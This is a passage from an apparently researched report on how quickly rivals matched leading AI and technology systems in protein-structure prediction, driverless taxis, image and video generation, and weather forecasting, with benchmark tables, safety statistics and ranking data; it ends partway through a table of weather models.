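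ByteDance's Protenix-v2, OpenDDE and ESMFold2, all open programs, appear to have overtaken AlphaFold 3 in 2026. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes ESMFold2, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's research institute Biohub released in May. It builds on a language model that learned many evolutionary patterns when Biohub's researchers trained it on billions of protein sequences. Biohub reports that ESMFold2 beats AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies bind. The researchers also used it to design new antibodies and other binding proteins, a high proportion of which worked in the laboratory.

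Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* compares all three. The company sells access to such models and profits from interest in new programs, but it did not develop these and says it began as a sceptic. The table shows how often each program placed the antibody roughly correctly.

| Program | FoldBench, 172 binding sites | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
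| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | – | 68.2% |

The stricter test is designed to exclude structures that the programs might have seen in training. On this test, the leads over AlphaFold 3 shrink from about 19–28 points to 4–7, and Protenix-v2 falls slightly behind. Some of the large FoldBench gains may therefore have come from such structures. Tamarind Bio also took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications instead of running the program itself, and a different number of attempts per target could change the result.

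The evidence that the new programs match AlphaFold 3 on antibodies is stronger than the evidence that they clearly beat it. AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, so matching it on antibodies took about two years, several times as long as on easier tasks. A single figure for how long it took to match AlphaFold 3 would hide this difference.

### Isomorphic's private engine

By the time open programs caught up with AlphaFold 3, its developers had moved on to a newer system. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a drug design engine that it has not released. The company tested it on Runs N' Poses, which groups small molecules and the proteins they bind to by their similarity to structures in the training data. On the least similar group, the company reports that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. It also reports 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions on a set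 of 334 difficult antibody complexes.

Such ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying success rates. If AlphaFold 3 succeeds on 10 percent of targets, a program that succeeds on 2.3 times as many reaches 23 percent, but if AlphaFold 3 succeeds on 30 percent, the same ratio means 69 percent, and a drug developer could rely on the program much more often.

Outsiders can sometimes judge a program without access to it. Nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold 2 in 2020, but CASP still established its lead, because DeepMind had to submit predictions before it could see the experimental structures. Outsiders cannot run IsoDDE either, and its reported results come from its developer's own tests on structures that were already known. Outsiders cannot check what the engine was trained on, how many versions the developer tried or which tests it left out.

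Some experts still take the results seriously. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at MIT, told Callaway and Naddaf that ESMFold2's predictions of interacting proteins were impressive but not very surprising, partly because Isomorphic's model had already made substantial gains. Isomorphic also has a strong record from its work on AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE was probably well ahead of every public program in February 2026.

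It is much less clear whether Isomorphic is still ahead. The three open programs improved on AlphaFold 3 within months of the announcement, but their published scores can't be compared directly with Isomorphic's, because they count any roughly correct antibody position and Isomorphic's count only very precise ones. A shared blind test could settle the question, and new structures would make one easier to organise. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) reports that the OpenBind project has released 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules attached. Researchers can use these to test open programs now, and could use future batches to test private ones if companies submitted predictions before the structures were released.

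A private lead could also last longer than earlier ones if the team had exclusive access to training data, because it could stay ahead even after rivals learned its method. AlphaFold 2 was trained on public structures, so rivals that understood the method could use the same examples. Far fewer structures of drugs bound to proteins are public, but drug companies have many of their own. OpenFold3's developers are working with several of these companies to train on their structures without making them public.

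### The end of the AlphaFold team and the 2026 contest

DeepMind no longer has a dedicated AlphaFold team. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared a Nobel Prize for it, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for Anthropic. News that DeepMind had dissolved the team followed in late July. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that other members had moved to Isomorphic Labs or to other Google projects, many of them more than a year earlier. The public server and the database of more than 200 million predicted structures remain available.

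John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised. He told Randolph that DeepMind had chosen a problem on which it could clearly tell whether it had succeeded, and had then succeeded. DeepMind had also stopped work on AlphaGo after reaching its goal. Unlike AlphaGo, however, structure prediction is still being developed in private, by Isomorphic, so DeepMind's withdrawal does not show that the original developers have given up their lead.

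CASP returned in 2026 with harder targets, including immune complexes, very large proteins and proteins with few known relatives. CASP (2026) counted 269 registered groups, many more than took part in 2020. The results came out at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes and immune complexes.

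The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and chooses among their results. Mao and Yang do not name those programs, so it is unclear whether the result depended on AlphaFold. The winners' own computing centre reported the win without giving the margins. The result shows that an outside team can now win across much of the contest, but not that anyone has opened a lead like DeepMind's in 2020.

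General-purpose models have started to predict protein structures too. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that coding agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang cites a test in which general models beat the best automated methods from early CASP contests, but argues that the models mostly remember known proteins. The answers to those contests have been public for years, so a blind test on new proteins would be much better evidence.

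## Driverless taxis: Waymo's lead, 2020 to 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has led the American market for driverless taxis since 2020. General Motors, Amazon and Tesla have all spent heavily on rival services, so a lack of competition cannot easily explain Waymo's lead.

This section measures progress by paid rides on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat and no safety monitor aboard. That is a stricter test than driving with an employee ready to take over, which many companies have shown their cars can do, because a company that removes the monitor must trust its software to handle situations that nobody planned for.

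### From Phoenix to 15 cities

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Growth was slow at first, but weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 American cities at the end of October, with London and Tokyo to follow.

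California's regulator provides the best recent count, about 357,000 driverless rides a week in the state in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly three-fifths of Waymo's cars were in California, according to Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city (listed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo was giving roughly 600,000 rides a week in total.

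Stumpf (2026) reports in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and planned to double its fleet by the end of the year. Demand may not keep up. Rides in California in September were only 8 percent above the previous peak in April, and Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

The cars use cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software compares the sensor readings with a detailed map Waymo made in advance, predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move, and chooses a path. When the software cannot choose a path, a remote employee can advise it. This happened about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026, so the service still depends on remote staff.

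### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers and counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

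The last row means about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32 percent of these to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

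Waymo has a stake in the result, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The reduction has also persisted as the service expanded. In an earlier, peer-reviewed version of the study, which covered 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and it now reports 93 percent fewer.

Average drivers may be the wrong comparison, since they include drunk and tired people in old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with people driving recent models. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to some 90 percent fewer injury claims. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not carry over to country roads or snow.

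Waymo's failures have mostly involved unusual situations. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after some hit gates and chains. That December it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. The same month, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. In 2026 Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

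### The American rivals

Cruise, which General Motors owned, came closest to matching Waymo. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, 20 months after Waymo opened in Phoenix. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

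Judged by when each company first offered a paid service, Cruise matched Waymo in under two years. But as Cruise grew, it failed to run the service safely and keep regulators' trust.

Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. Its rides were free at first, so they did not meet the measure used here. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, but kept a monitor in the car until January 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven a million miles without monitors by 3 September 2026. Waymo reached that distance in January 2023, more than three and a half years earlier.

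### Whether the lead is worldwide

Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, has been much closer to Waymo than any American rival has. It won permission to charge for fully driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. In October 2025 Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier.

Apollo Go's lag behind Waymo is similar when measured by distance driven. According to FintecDaily (2026), Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026 put Apollo Go's fully driverless distance above 240 million kilometres, or about 150 million miles. Waymo passed 150 million miles towards the end of 2025, so Apollo Go was roughly eight months behind. Chinese language models trailed American ones by about as much, on average, between 2023 and 2025.

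| Service | First paid driverless rides | Driverless miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020 | 271 million by June 2026 |
| Cruise | June 2022 | About 5 million by autumn 2023 |
| Apollo Go | August 2022 | About 150 million by mid-2026 |
| Tesla | January 2026 | 1 million by September 2026 |

Waymo's lead then widened. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan lost contact with Baidu's computers and stopped where they were, some on elevated roads. An Ifeng article (2026) reports 80 to 100 stopped cars and passengers stuck for nearly two hours. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu records at least 100 cars and no reported injuries.

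Apollo Go closed in Wuhan, its largest market, for four months and then returned only to some outer districts. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also stopped issuing robotaxi permits until July. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) across all its cities in the third quarter. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone.

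Waymo is ahead worldwide, but until the Wuhan failure it led Apollo Go by only months. It is hard to tell how much of the present gap is technical. The San Francisco power cut had stopped Waymo's cars in much the same way, and regulators there let the service continue. There is also no public study of Apollo Go's crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each reported a fleet of about 1,000 robotaxis around the start of 2026, though some of the cars ran with staff aboard. WeRide also runs a driverless service in Abu Dhabi.

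The American and Chinese services have not yet competed directly, and American rules on Chinese software in cars make it unlikely that they will in the United States. The first comparison may come in London. Apollo Go began road tests there with Uber and Lyft in July 2026, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026), and Waymo also plans a service there.

### Why catching up takes years

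Facebook rebuilt AlphaGo Zero within months because DeepMind's paper contained most of what Facebook needed, and it could test the result by playing more games. A company can't catch up with Waymo this way, because its software must handle situations that come up once in millions of miles, and the company can discover some of them only by driving.

The distances needed to prove that a car is safe are enormous. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless service were exactly as dangerous, with a death rate of *r* per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

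P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

For 95 percent confidence that the service is safer, this chance must fall to 0.05, which happens when *rn* is about 3. With *r* at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 250 million miles without a death. The same formula, with the human rates from Waymo's study, gives much shorter distances for less serious crashes.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash |
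|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

Even Waymo has not passed the last test. Its cars had driven more than 300 million miles by October 2026 (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026), which would be far enough if no one had died in crashes that involved them. But at least two people have, although in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo from behind. Two deaths raise the required distance to about 525 million miles. The calculation is rough, because the national death rate includes deaths on country roads and freeways, where Waymo has done little driving.

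No regulator demands this much proof before a service opens, and Waymo started in Phoenix with far fewer miles. Before each release, Waymo relies on a *safety case*, a formal argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A rival can read about the method, but it has to produce evidence for its own cars. A company whose cars have driven few miles can also have a serious flaw it has not yet discovered, as Cruise did.

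In each new city, Waymo needs permits, a map, depots, chargers, cleaners and people to rescue stranded cars. California's approval in August 2026 let Waymo expand to 18 counties, but the company still has to build up service there gradually.

A driverless taxi service costs a great deal before it makes a profit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October, according to Hong. Few companies can afford to spend this much, and General Motors found that money alone is not enough to succeed.

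### Tesla's cheaper approach

Tesla could make much of Waymo's advantage irrelevant if its approach works. Its cars rely on cameras, without lidar or detailed maps, and it builds them in its own factories. Each car would then cost less, and Tesla would need less preparation to enter a new city. It also collects driving data from the millions of cars it has sold, whose owners supervise the software.

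Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this view. Tesla extended its unsupervised service to the whole Austin area by June. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that no car there still carried a monitor. The fleet's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 to a million in about six weeks. Tesla reached a million miles eight months after removing the first monitors, while Waymo took 27 months from its public opening in Phoenix.

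Tesla's robotaxi service is still tiny. Elon Musk had predicted 500 cars by the end of 2025. 刘 (2026), in *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, found only about 20 running without monitors in June 2026. Texas had 42 Tesla robotaxis registered, compared with 577 from Waymo. Musk said Tesla was waiting for a better version of the software before adding many more, which suggests that the price of the cars was not holding it back. Over the summer, Tesla's unsupervised cars drove about 14,000 miles a day, roughly 4 percent of Waymo's mileage in California.

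The safety of Tesla's robotaxis is hard to judge. In July its head of AI said the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had passed with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Waymo's figures for Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 over that distance, so an average driver would have had a 29 percent chance of avoiding any. Federal data list 17 crashes in Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, all with monitors aboard, but they don't include the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

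Cheap cars may also save less than they appear to. Pony.ai's finance chief told 刘 that charging, insurance, maintenance, parking and remote staff make up a large share of the cost, and that cutting only the vehicle's price gives little advantage. Tesla would have to pay for these in every city too. It could still grow faster than Waymo did, but to catch up quickly, it would need software that works without monitors in thousands of cars, which it had not shown by September 2026.

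## Image and video generation: OpenAI's early leads, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI was the first company to show AI-generated pictures that were convincing for almost anything a user could describe (DALL-E 2, April 2022) and the first to show realistic minute-long AI-generated videos (Sora, February 2024). Rivals released similar systems to the public within five months each time. They caught up much faster than Waymo's rivals because a developer can put an image generator online as soon as it works, without permits, cars or depots. Many companies also had an incentive to compete because advertisers, film-makers and ordinary users would pay for the results.

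### How a diffusion model makes a picture

The first DALL-E, from January 2021, worked like a language model. It represented a picture as 1,024 symbols and predicted them one at a time. OpenAI then switched to *diffusion*, in which the network learns to recover clean pictures from noisy ones, with each picture's caption as a guide. AlphaFold 3 later used the same technique to position atoms.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and the user's text. The network's first estimate of the picture is blurry because many pictures would fit the text. The program shifts the noise slightly towards that estimate and runs the network again. It repeats this tens of times, until no noise is left.

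The network also trains on some pictures without captions, so it can make an estimate with or without text. Developers use the difference between the two to make pictures follow the text more closely:

guided estimate = estimate without text + g × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

Suppose the text is "a snowy field", and the network estimates the brightness of one point as 0.4 without the text and 0.5 with it. If g is 3, the guided estimate is 0.4 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.4), or 0.7. A high g gives pictures that match the text well but look alike and can have garish colours.

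DALL-E 2 used the text in two stages, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) writes as

p(x | y) = p(x | z, y) × p(z | y)

Here y is the caption, x the picture and z a list of numbers that summarises the picture. One network generates z from the caption, and a second makes a picture that fits z. The lists come from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. Google's Imagen left out the first stage. It used a large language model to turn the caption into numbers and passed these straight to the diffusion model.

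### The image rivals of 2022

OpenAI's lead in 2021 is easy to overlook because the company did not release DALL-E to the public. That May, a Chinese team led from Tsinghua University published CogView, a similar model, and reported that it scored better than DALL-E on an automatic test of picture quality.

Much of DALL-E 2's method was public before its release in 2022. University researchers had invented diffusion models in 2015 and made them practical in 2020. OpenAI had published its own improvements to them in 2021 and had released CLIP's trained weights. In December 2021 it also described GLIDE, a model that used most of the same method, so rivals had nearly four months to study it before DALL-E 2 came out. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI reported that people found DALL-E 2's pictures about as realistic as GLIDE's but clearly more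 varied.

OpenAI presented DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022, and Google presented Imagen less than seven weeks later. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google's paper on Imagen, compared the two on about 200 prompts in 11 categories, with 25 raters for each category. The raters compared sets of eight randomly chosen pictures from each model and preferred Imagen's both for how they looked and for how well they fitted the caption. Google wrote the prompts and ran the test, so the result is better evidence that Imagen had caught up than that it was ahead.

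Neither company let everyone use its model at first. Midjourney, a small independent laboratory, opened its image generator to the public on 12 July. The start-up Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, four and a half months after DALL-E 2's debut. OpenAI dropped its waiting list only in late September.

Of these models, Imagen is the best example of one that matched OpenAI's work independently. Stable Diffusion caught up quickly partly because OpenAI had released CLIP's weights. It used part of CLIP to process its captions, and its developers trained it on a public collection of images that volunteers had filtered with CLIP.

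### What changes for video

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explains how Sora generates all the frames of a video together. If it made each frame separately, the video would flicker, because nothing would keep a face or a coat the same from one frame to the next. One network compresses the video in both space and time. The program cuts the compressed video into patches, each covering a small area for a short time, and a transformer removes the noise from all of them together. Every patch can draw on information from every other, so a dog that walks behind a post often looks the same when it comes out the other side. A final network turns the result back into pixels.

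This takes a lot of computation. OpenAI has not published Sora's settings, but a ten-second clip might have 240 frames of 1,280 by 720 pixels. Shrinking it eightfold in width and height and fourfold in time would leave 60 frames of 160 by 90 positions. If a patch covers two by two positions, each frame has 3,600 patches and the clip has 216,000. That is 60 times as many patches as a single picture of that size, so comparing every patch with every other takes 3,600 times as much work.

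Good captions mattered too. Few videos come with a detailed description, so OpenAI trained a separate model to write one for each training video, as it had done with pictures for DALL-E 3.

OpenAI withheld the details, but it cited public work for nearly every component. Google researchers had introduced the transformer in 2017. The compression method came from German university researchers and a colleague at Runway, a start-up that later competed with Sora. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* notes that others had already used transformers for video, diffusion for video, and both together for images. Agrim Gupta and colleagues had combined transformers and diffusion for video in a December 2023 paper that OpenAI cites. Gupta later helped build Google's Veo 2. OpenAI's advantage probably came mostly from the amount of computing power it used, since its report shows the samples improving markedly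 as training went on.

### Shown in February, released in December

A *lead in demonstration* lasts from the day a developer first shows a result until the day a rival shows a similar one. A *lead in release* starts when ordinary users can run the system. OpenAI had a lead in demonstration with Sora, but not a lead in release.

| Model | First shown | Open to users |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024, for paying ChatGPT users |
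| Kling (Kuaishou, China) | 6 June 2024 | 24 July 2024 worldwide |
| Dream Machine (Luma AI) | 12 June 2024 | 12 June 2024 |
| Gen-3 Alpha (Runway) | 17 June 2024 | 1 July 2024, for paying users |

At first only selected artists and safety testers could use Sora, as Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* reported. Kling's first users also needed an invitation, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024). Kuaishou made it available worldwide within seven weeks. Luma let anyone try Dream Machine from the start, which SiliconANGLE (2024) contrasted with Sora's closed access. Dream Machine had been publicly available for almost six months when OpenAI released Sora. Runway had offered an earlier, weaker video tool since 2023.

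It is uncertain whether these rivals matched the version of Sora shown in February. In *Impressive KLING AI video generator now available internationally* (2024), The Decoder judged from the demonstrations that Kling could rival Sora, less than four months after Sora's debut. But companies choose their best clips for demonstrations, and outsiders could not give both models the same prompts. Kling's first web users also made clips of at most ten seconds, far short of the two minutes Kuaishou had advertised.

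The version OpenAI released, Sora Turbo, was clearly not ahead. A week later Google announced Veo 2 and published a comparison in which 59 percent of raters preferred Veo 2 and 27 percent preferred Sora Turbo (Meyer 2024, *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora*). If the remaining 14 percent count as draws, Veo 2 scored 66 percent, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Kling 1.5 came closer to Veo 2, which won just under half of the votes against it.

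Google ran the comparison between Veo 2 and Sora itself, under uneven conditions. According to Google DeepMind's *Veo 2* page, raters watched eight seconds of Veo 2 but only five of Sora for each of 1,003 prompts. OpenAI had also made Sora Turbo much faster than the model it demonstrated in February, which may have reduced its quality. Veo 2 may therefore have beaten Sora Turbo without matching the February model.

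### Sora 2 and the end of the product

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the next version of Sora, which could generate speech and sound effects that matched the picture. Google's Veo 3 had generated sound since May. By December, Veo 3.1 was just ahead of Sora 2 Pro in a ranking based on users' votes, according to SiliconFlow's *Text to Video Models*.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. It shut the app and website on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the last day for developers who had built Sora into their own products. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users had fallen to less than half their peak of about a million. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted its scarce computing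 power for business products, as competition from Anthropic and Google grew.

OpenAI was still close to the front when it gave up. In the rankings of 6 March, its best video model was 14 points behind Google's, a gap within the margin of error. OpenAI left while others were still competing because it had better uses for its chips, whereas DeepMind had retired AlphaGo after reaching its goal. OpenAI may yet return indirectly. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, reports talks to hand Sora to a film-technology start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, its former research head. The two sides had not agreed on terms by October, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the trained weights.

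### Who leads in late 2026

The main rankings come from blind votes. A visitor to a site such as Arena or Artificial Analysis sees results from two unnamed models for the same prompt and picks the better one. The site calculates each model's rating from these votes, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. Arena (2026) and its later rankings show how quickly the order of video models changed.

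| Date | First place | Best model from another company | OpenAI's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Google, 1,381 | OpenAI, 1,367 | 1,367 (4th) |
| 12 May 2026 | ByteDance, 1,457 | Alibaba, 1,435 | 1,368 (4th) |
| About September 2026 | Google, 1,515 | Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, 1,494 | 1,367 (11th) |

OpenAI's score hardly changed after it stopped improving Sora, but by September the company had fallen seven places. In Arena's May ranking, ByteDance led Google by 85 points, enough to win about 62 percent of head-to-head votes. Google regained the lead within about four months. Its 21-point lead in Arena's *Text to video* ranking means it would win about 53 percent of votes against the second-placed company, and the margins of error on the two scores are 15 and 19 points. The top score had risen by 134 points in about six months, so Google's lead equaled about one month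 of progress.

The order below first place kept changing. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the video ranking in the top three in early September, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). By mid-November, IT之家 ranked it eighth, behind two ByteDance models.

Open-weight video models are close behind too. The Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of its H3 model in July 2026, and around September H3 was 53 points behind Google on Arena. In November, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported that an open-weight model was in the top three on Artificial Analysis.

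First place in image generation has also passed between companies. Midjourney v6 led when Artificial Analysis opened its image ranking in 2024, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. That August, Google's own study, *Imagen 3* (2024), ranked its new model ahead of Midjourney v6 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3, based on 366,569 ratings. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 was first on Arena with 1,248 points, 11 ahead of Google and 74 ahead of xAI, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image then took first place with 1,266 points, a 22-point lead, according to CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*.

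By the end of November, a score of 1,266 points was too low for the top ten. IT之家 reported that ByteDance's new Seedream 5.5 had entered in eleventh place with 1,296 points and was the highest-ranked Chinese model. Developers outside China therefore held the top ten places in images, though Chinese companies had led in video that spring.

### Where the votes mislead

Votes measure taste, so the prettier of two pictures may win even if it leaves out something the prompt asked for, and a clip with sound has an advantage over a silent one. Most voters also never try to use the result in an advertisement or a film, where small faults matter more.

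The same model can rank very differently on different sites. Sora 2 Pro was fourth on Arena in March 2026 but 19th on Artificial Analysis when OpenAI announced the closure. The sites have different voters and prompts, and many models have nearly equal scores, so a small difference in rating can move a model many places.

Developers also test models under false names before release. In April 2026 an anonymous video model called HappyHorse debuted in first place on Artificial Analysis, and Dora (2026) collected competing rumours about who had made it. In August, ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) described an image model on Arena called "mona-lisa-1", which users traced to OpenAI through a hidden watermark. Secret tests keep a famous name from swaying voters, but they also let a developer try several versions and release the one that scores highest, which may simply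 be the luckiest. If five versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 15 points, the highest score would be about nine points too high on average, though the error would shrink as more votes came in.

Tests with fixed prompts avoid some of these problems but introduce others. 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) reports an October image-to-video test in which MiniMax H3 scored 71.5 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash scored 67.4. The testers gave zero for any prompt that a model refused or could not complete, for instance when its developer restricts videos of real people. Google's model lost points this way, so part of MiniMax's lead may reflect looser restrictions rather than better video.

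## Weather forecasting: several models within months, 2022 to 2026

Between November 2022 and June 2023, four teams reported that their neural networks had beaten the world's best physics-based weather forecast. Huawei was first, and DeepMind followed about seven weeks later. Within six months of DeepMind's paper, two teams in Shanghai reported that their models were at least as good as DeepMind's.

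### Physics and the learned alternative

The forecast they beat comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), it starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis. ECMWF makes the analysis by combining observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own latest short forecast.

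A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and uses the equations for moving air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until the forecast reaches day ten. Clouds and other processes smaller than a box need approximate formulas, which experts improve slowly by hand.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Its training data come from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. To make ERA5, ECMWF ran one modern version of its forecasting system over decades of old observations, which produced a consistent record for every hour since 1940. Most developers train on the years since 1979. The network sees the weather at one moment, often with the weather six hours earlier, and learns to predict the next six hours:

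X(t + 6h) = f(X(t), X(t − 6h))

Here X is the state of the whole atmosphere and f is the network. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. In DeepMind's GraphCast, X holds 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe, and the ten-day forecast takes under a minute on one chip.

The main difficulty is that errors build up, because after the first step the network works from its own imperfect output. Developers reduce the buildup by also training the network on several steps in a row.

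### From Keisler to FuXi

The first two of these models appeared in February 2022. Keisler built one of them alone and described it in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (2022). The model passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh that covers the globe evenly, unlike a latitude-longitude grid, whose points crowd together at the poles. It was generally more accurate than the main American physics-based model but somewhat less accurate than ECMWF's, and its grid was coarse, with points one degree apart.

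*FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022) came from NVIDIA, a US national laboratory and several universities. It was the first AI weather model with a quarter-degree grid, or about 30 kilometres. Its forecasts were roughly as accurate as ECMWF's up to three days ahead, but less accurate beyond that.

Forecasters often compare models on Z500, which is closely related to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five and a half kilometres up. Its pattern shows the large areas of high and low pressure that steer the weather. In five-day forecasts, FourCastNet's typical error in the 500-hectopascal height was about 49 metres, while ECMWF's was 34.

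Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) cut the error to 30 metres. It represents the atmosphere in three dimensions instead of as a stack of flat maps, and it uses four networks, which predict 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours ahead. A 31-hour forecast uses the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour networks once each. A seven-day forecast takes seven steps instead of FourCastNet's 28, so errors have fewer chances to build up.

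*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used a larger and finer network of the same general kind as Keisler's. It beat ECMWF's forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead, and beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2 percent of the 252 measures Huawei had reported. Training GraphCast once took about four weeks, so DeepMind must have been well into the project when Huawei's paper appeared.

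Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) built FengWu mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. It beat GraphCast on 80 percent of 880 measures. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) at Fudan University built FuXi, which runs three copies of one network in turn, each tuned for a different period: days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. FuXi equalled GraphCast for the first seven days and did better after that.

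| Model | Preprint | Formal publication | Result against ECMWF's physics-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's model | February 2022 | None by 2025 | Somewhat behind |
| FourCastNet | February 2022 | 2023 | Level for three days, then behind |
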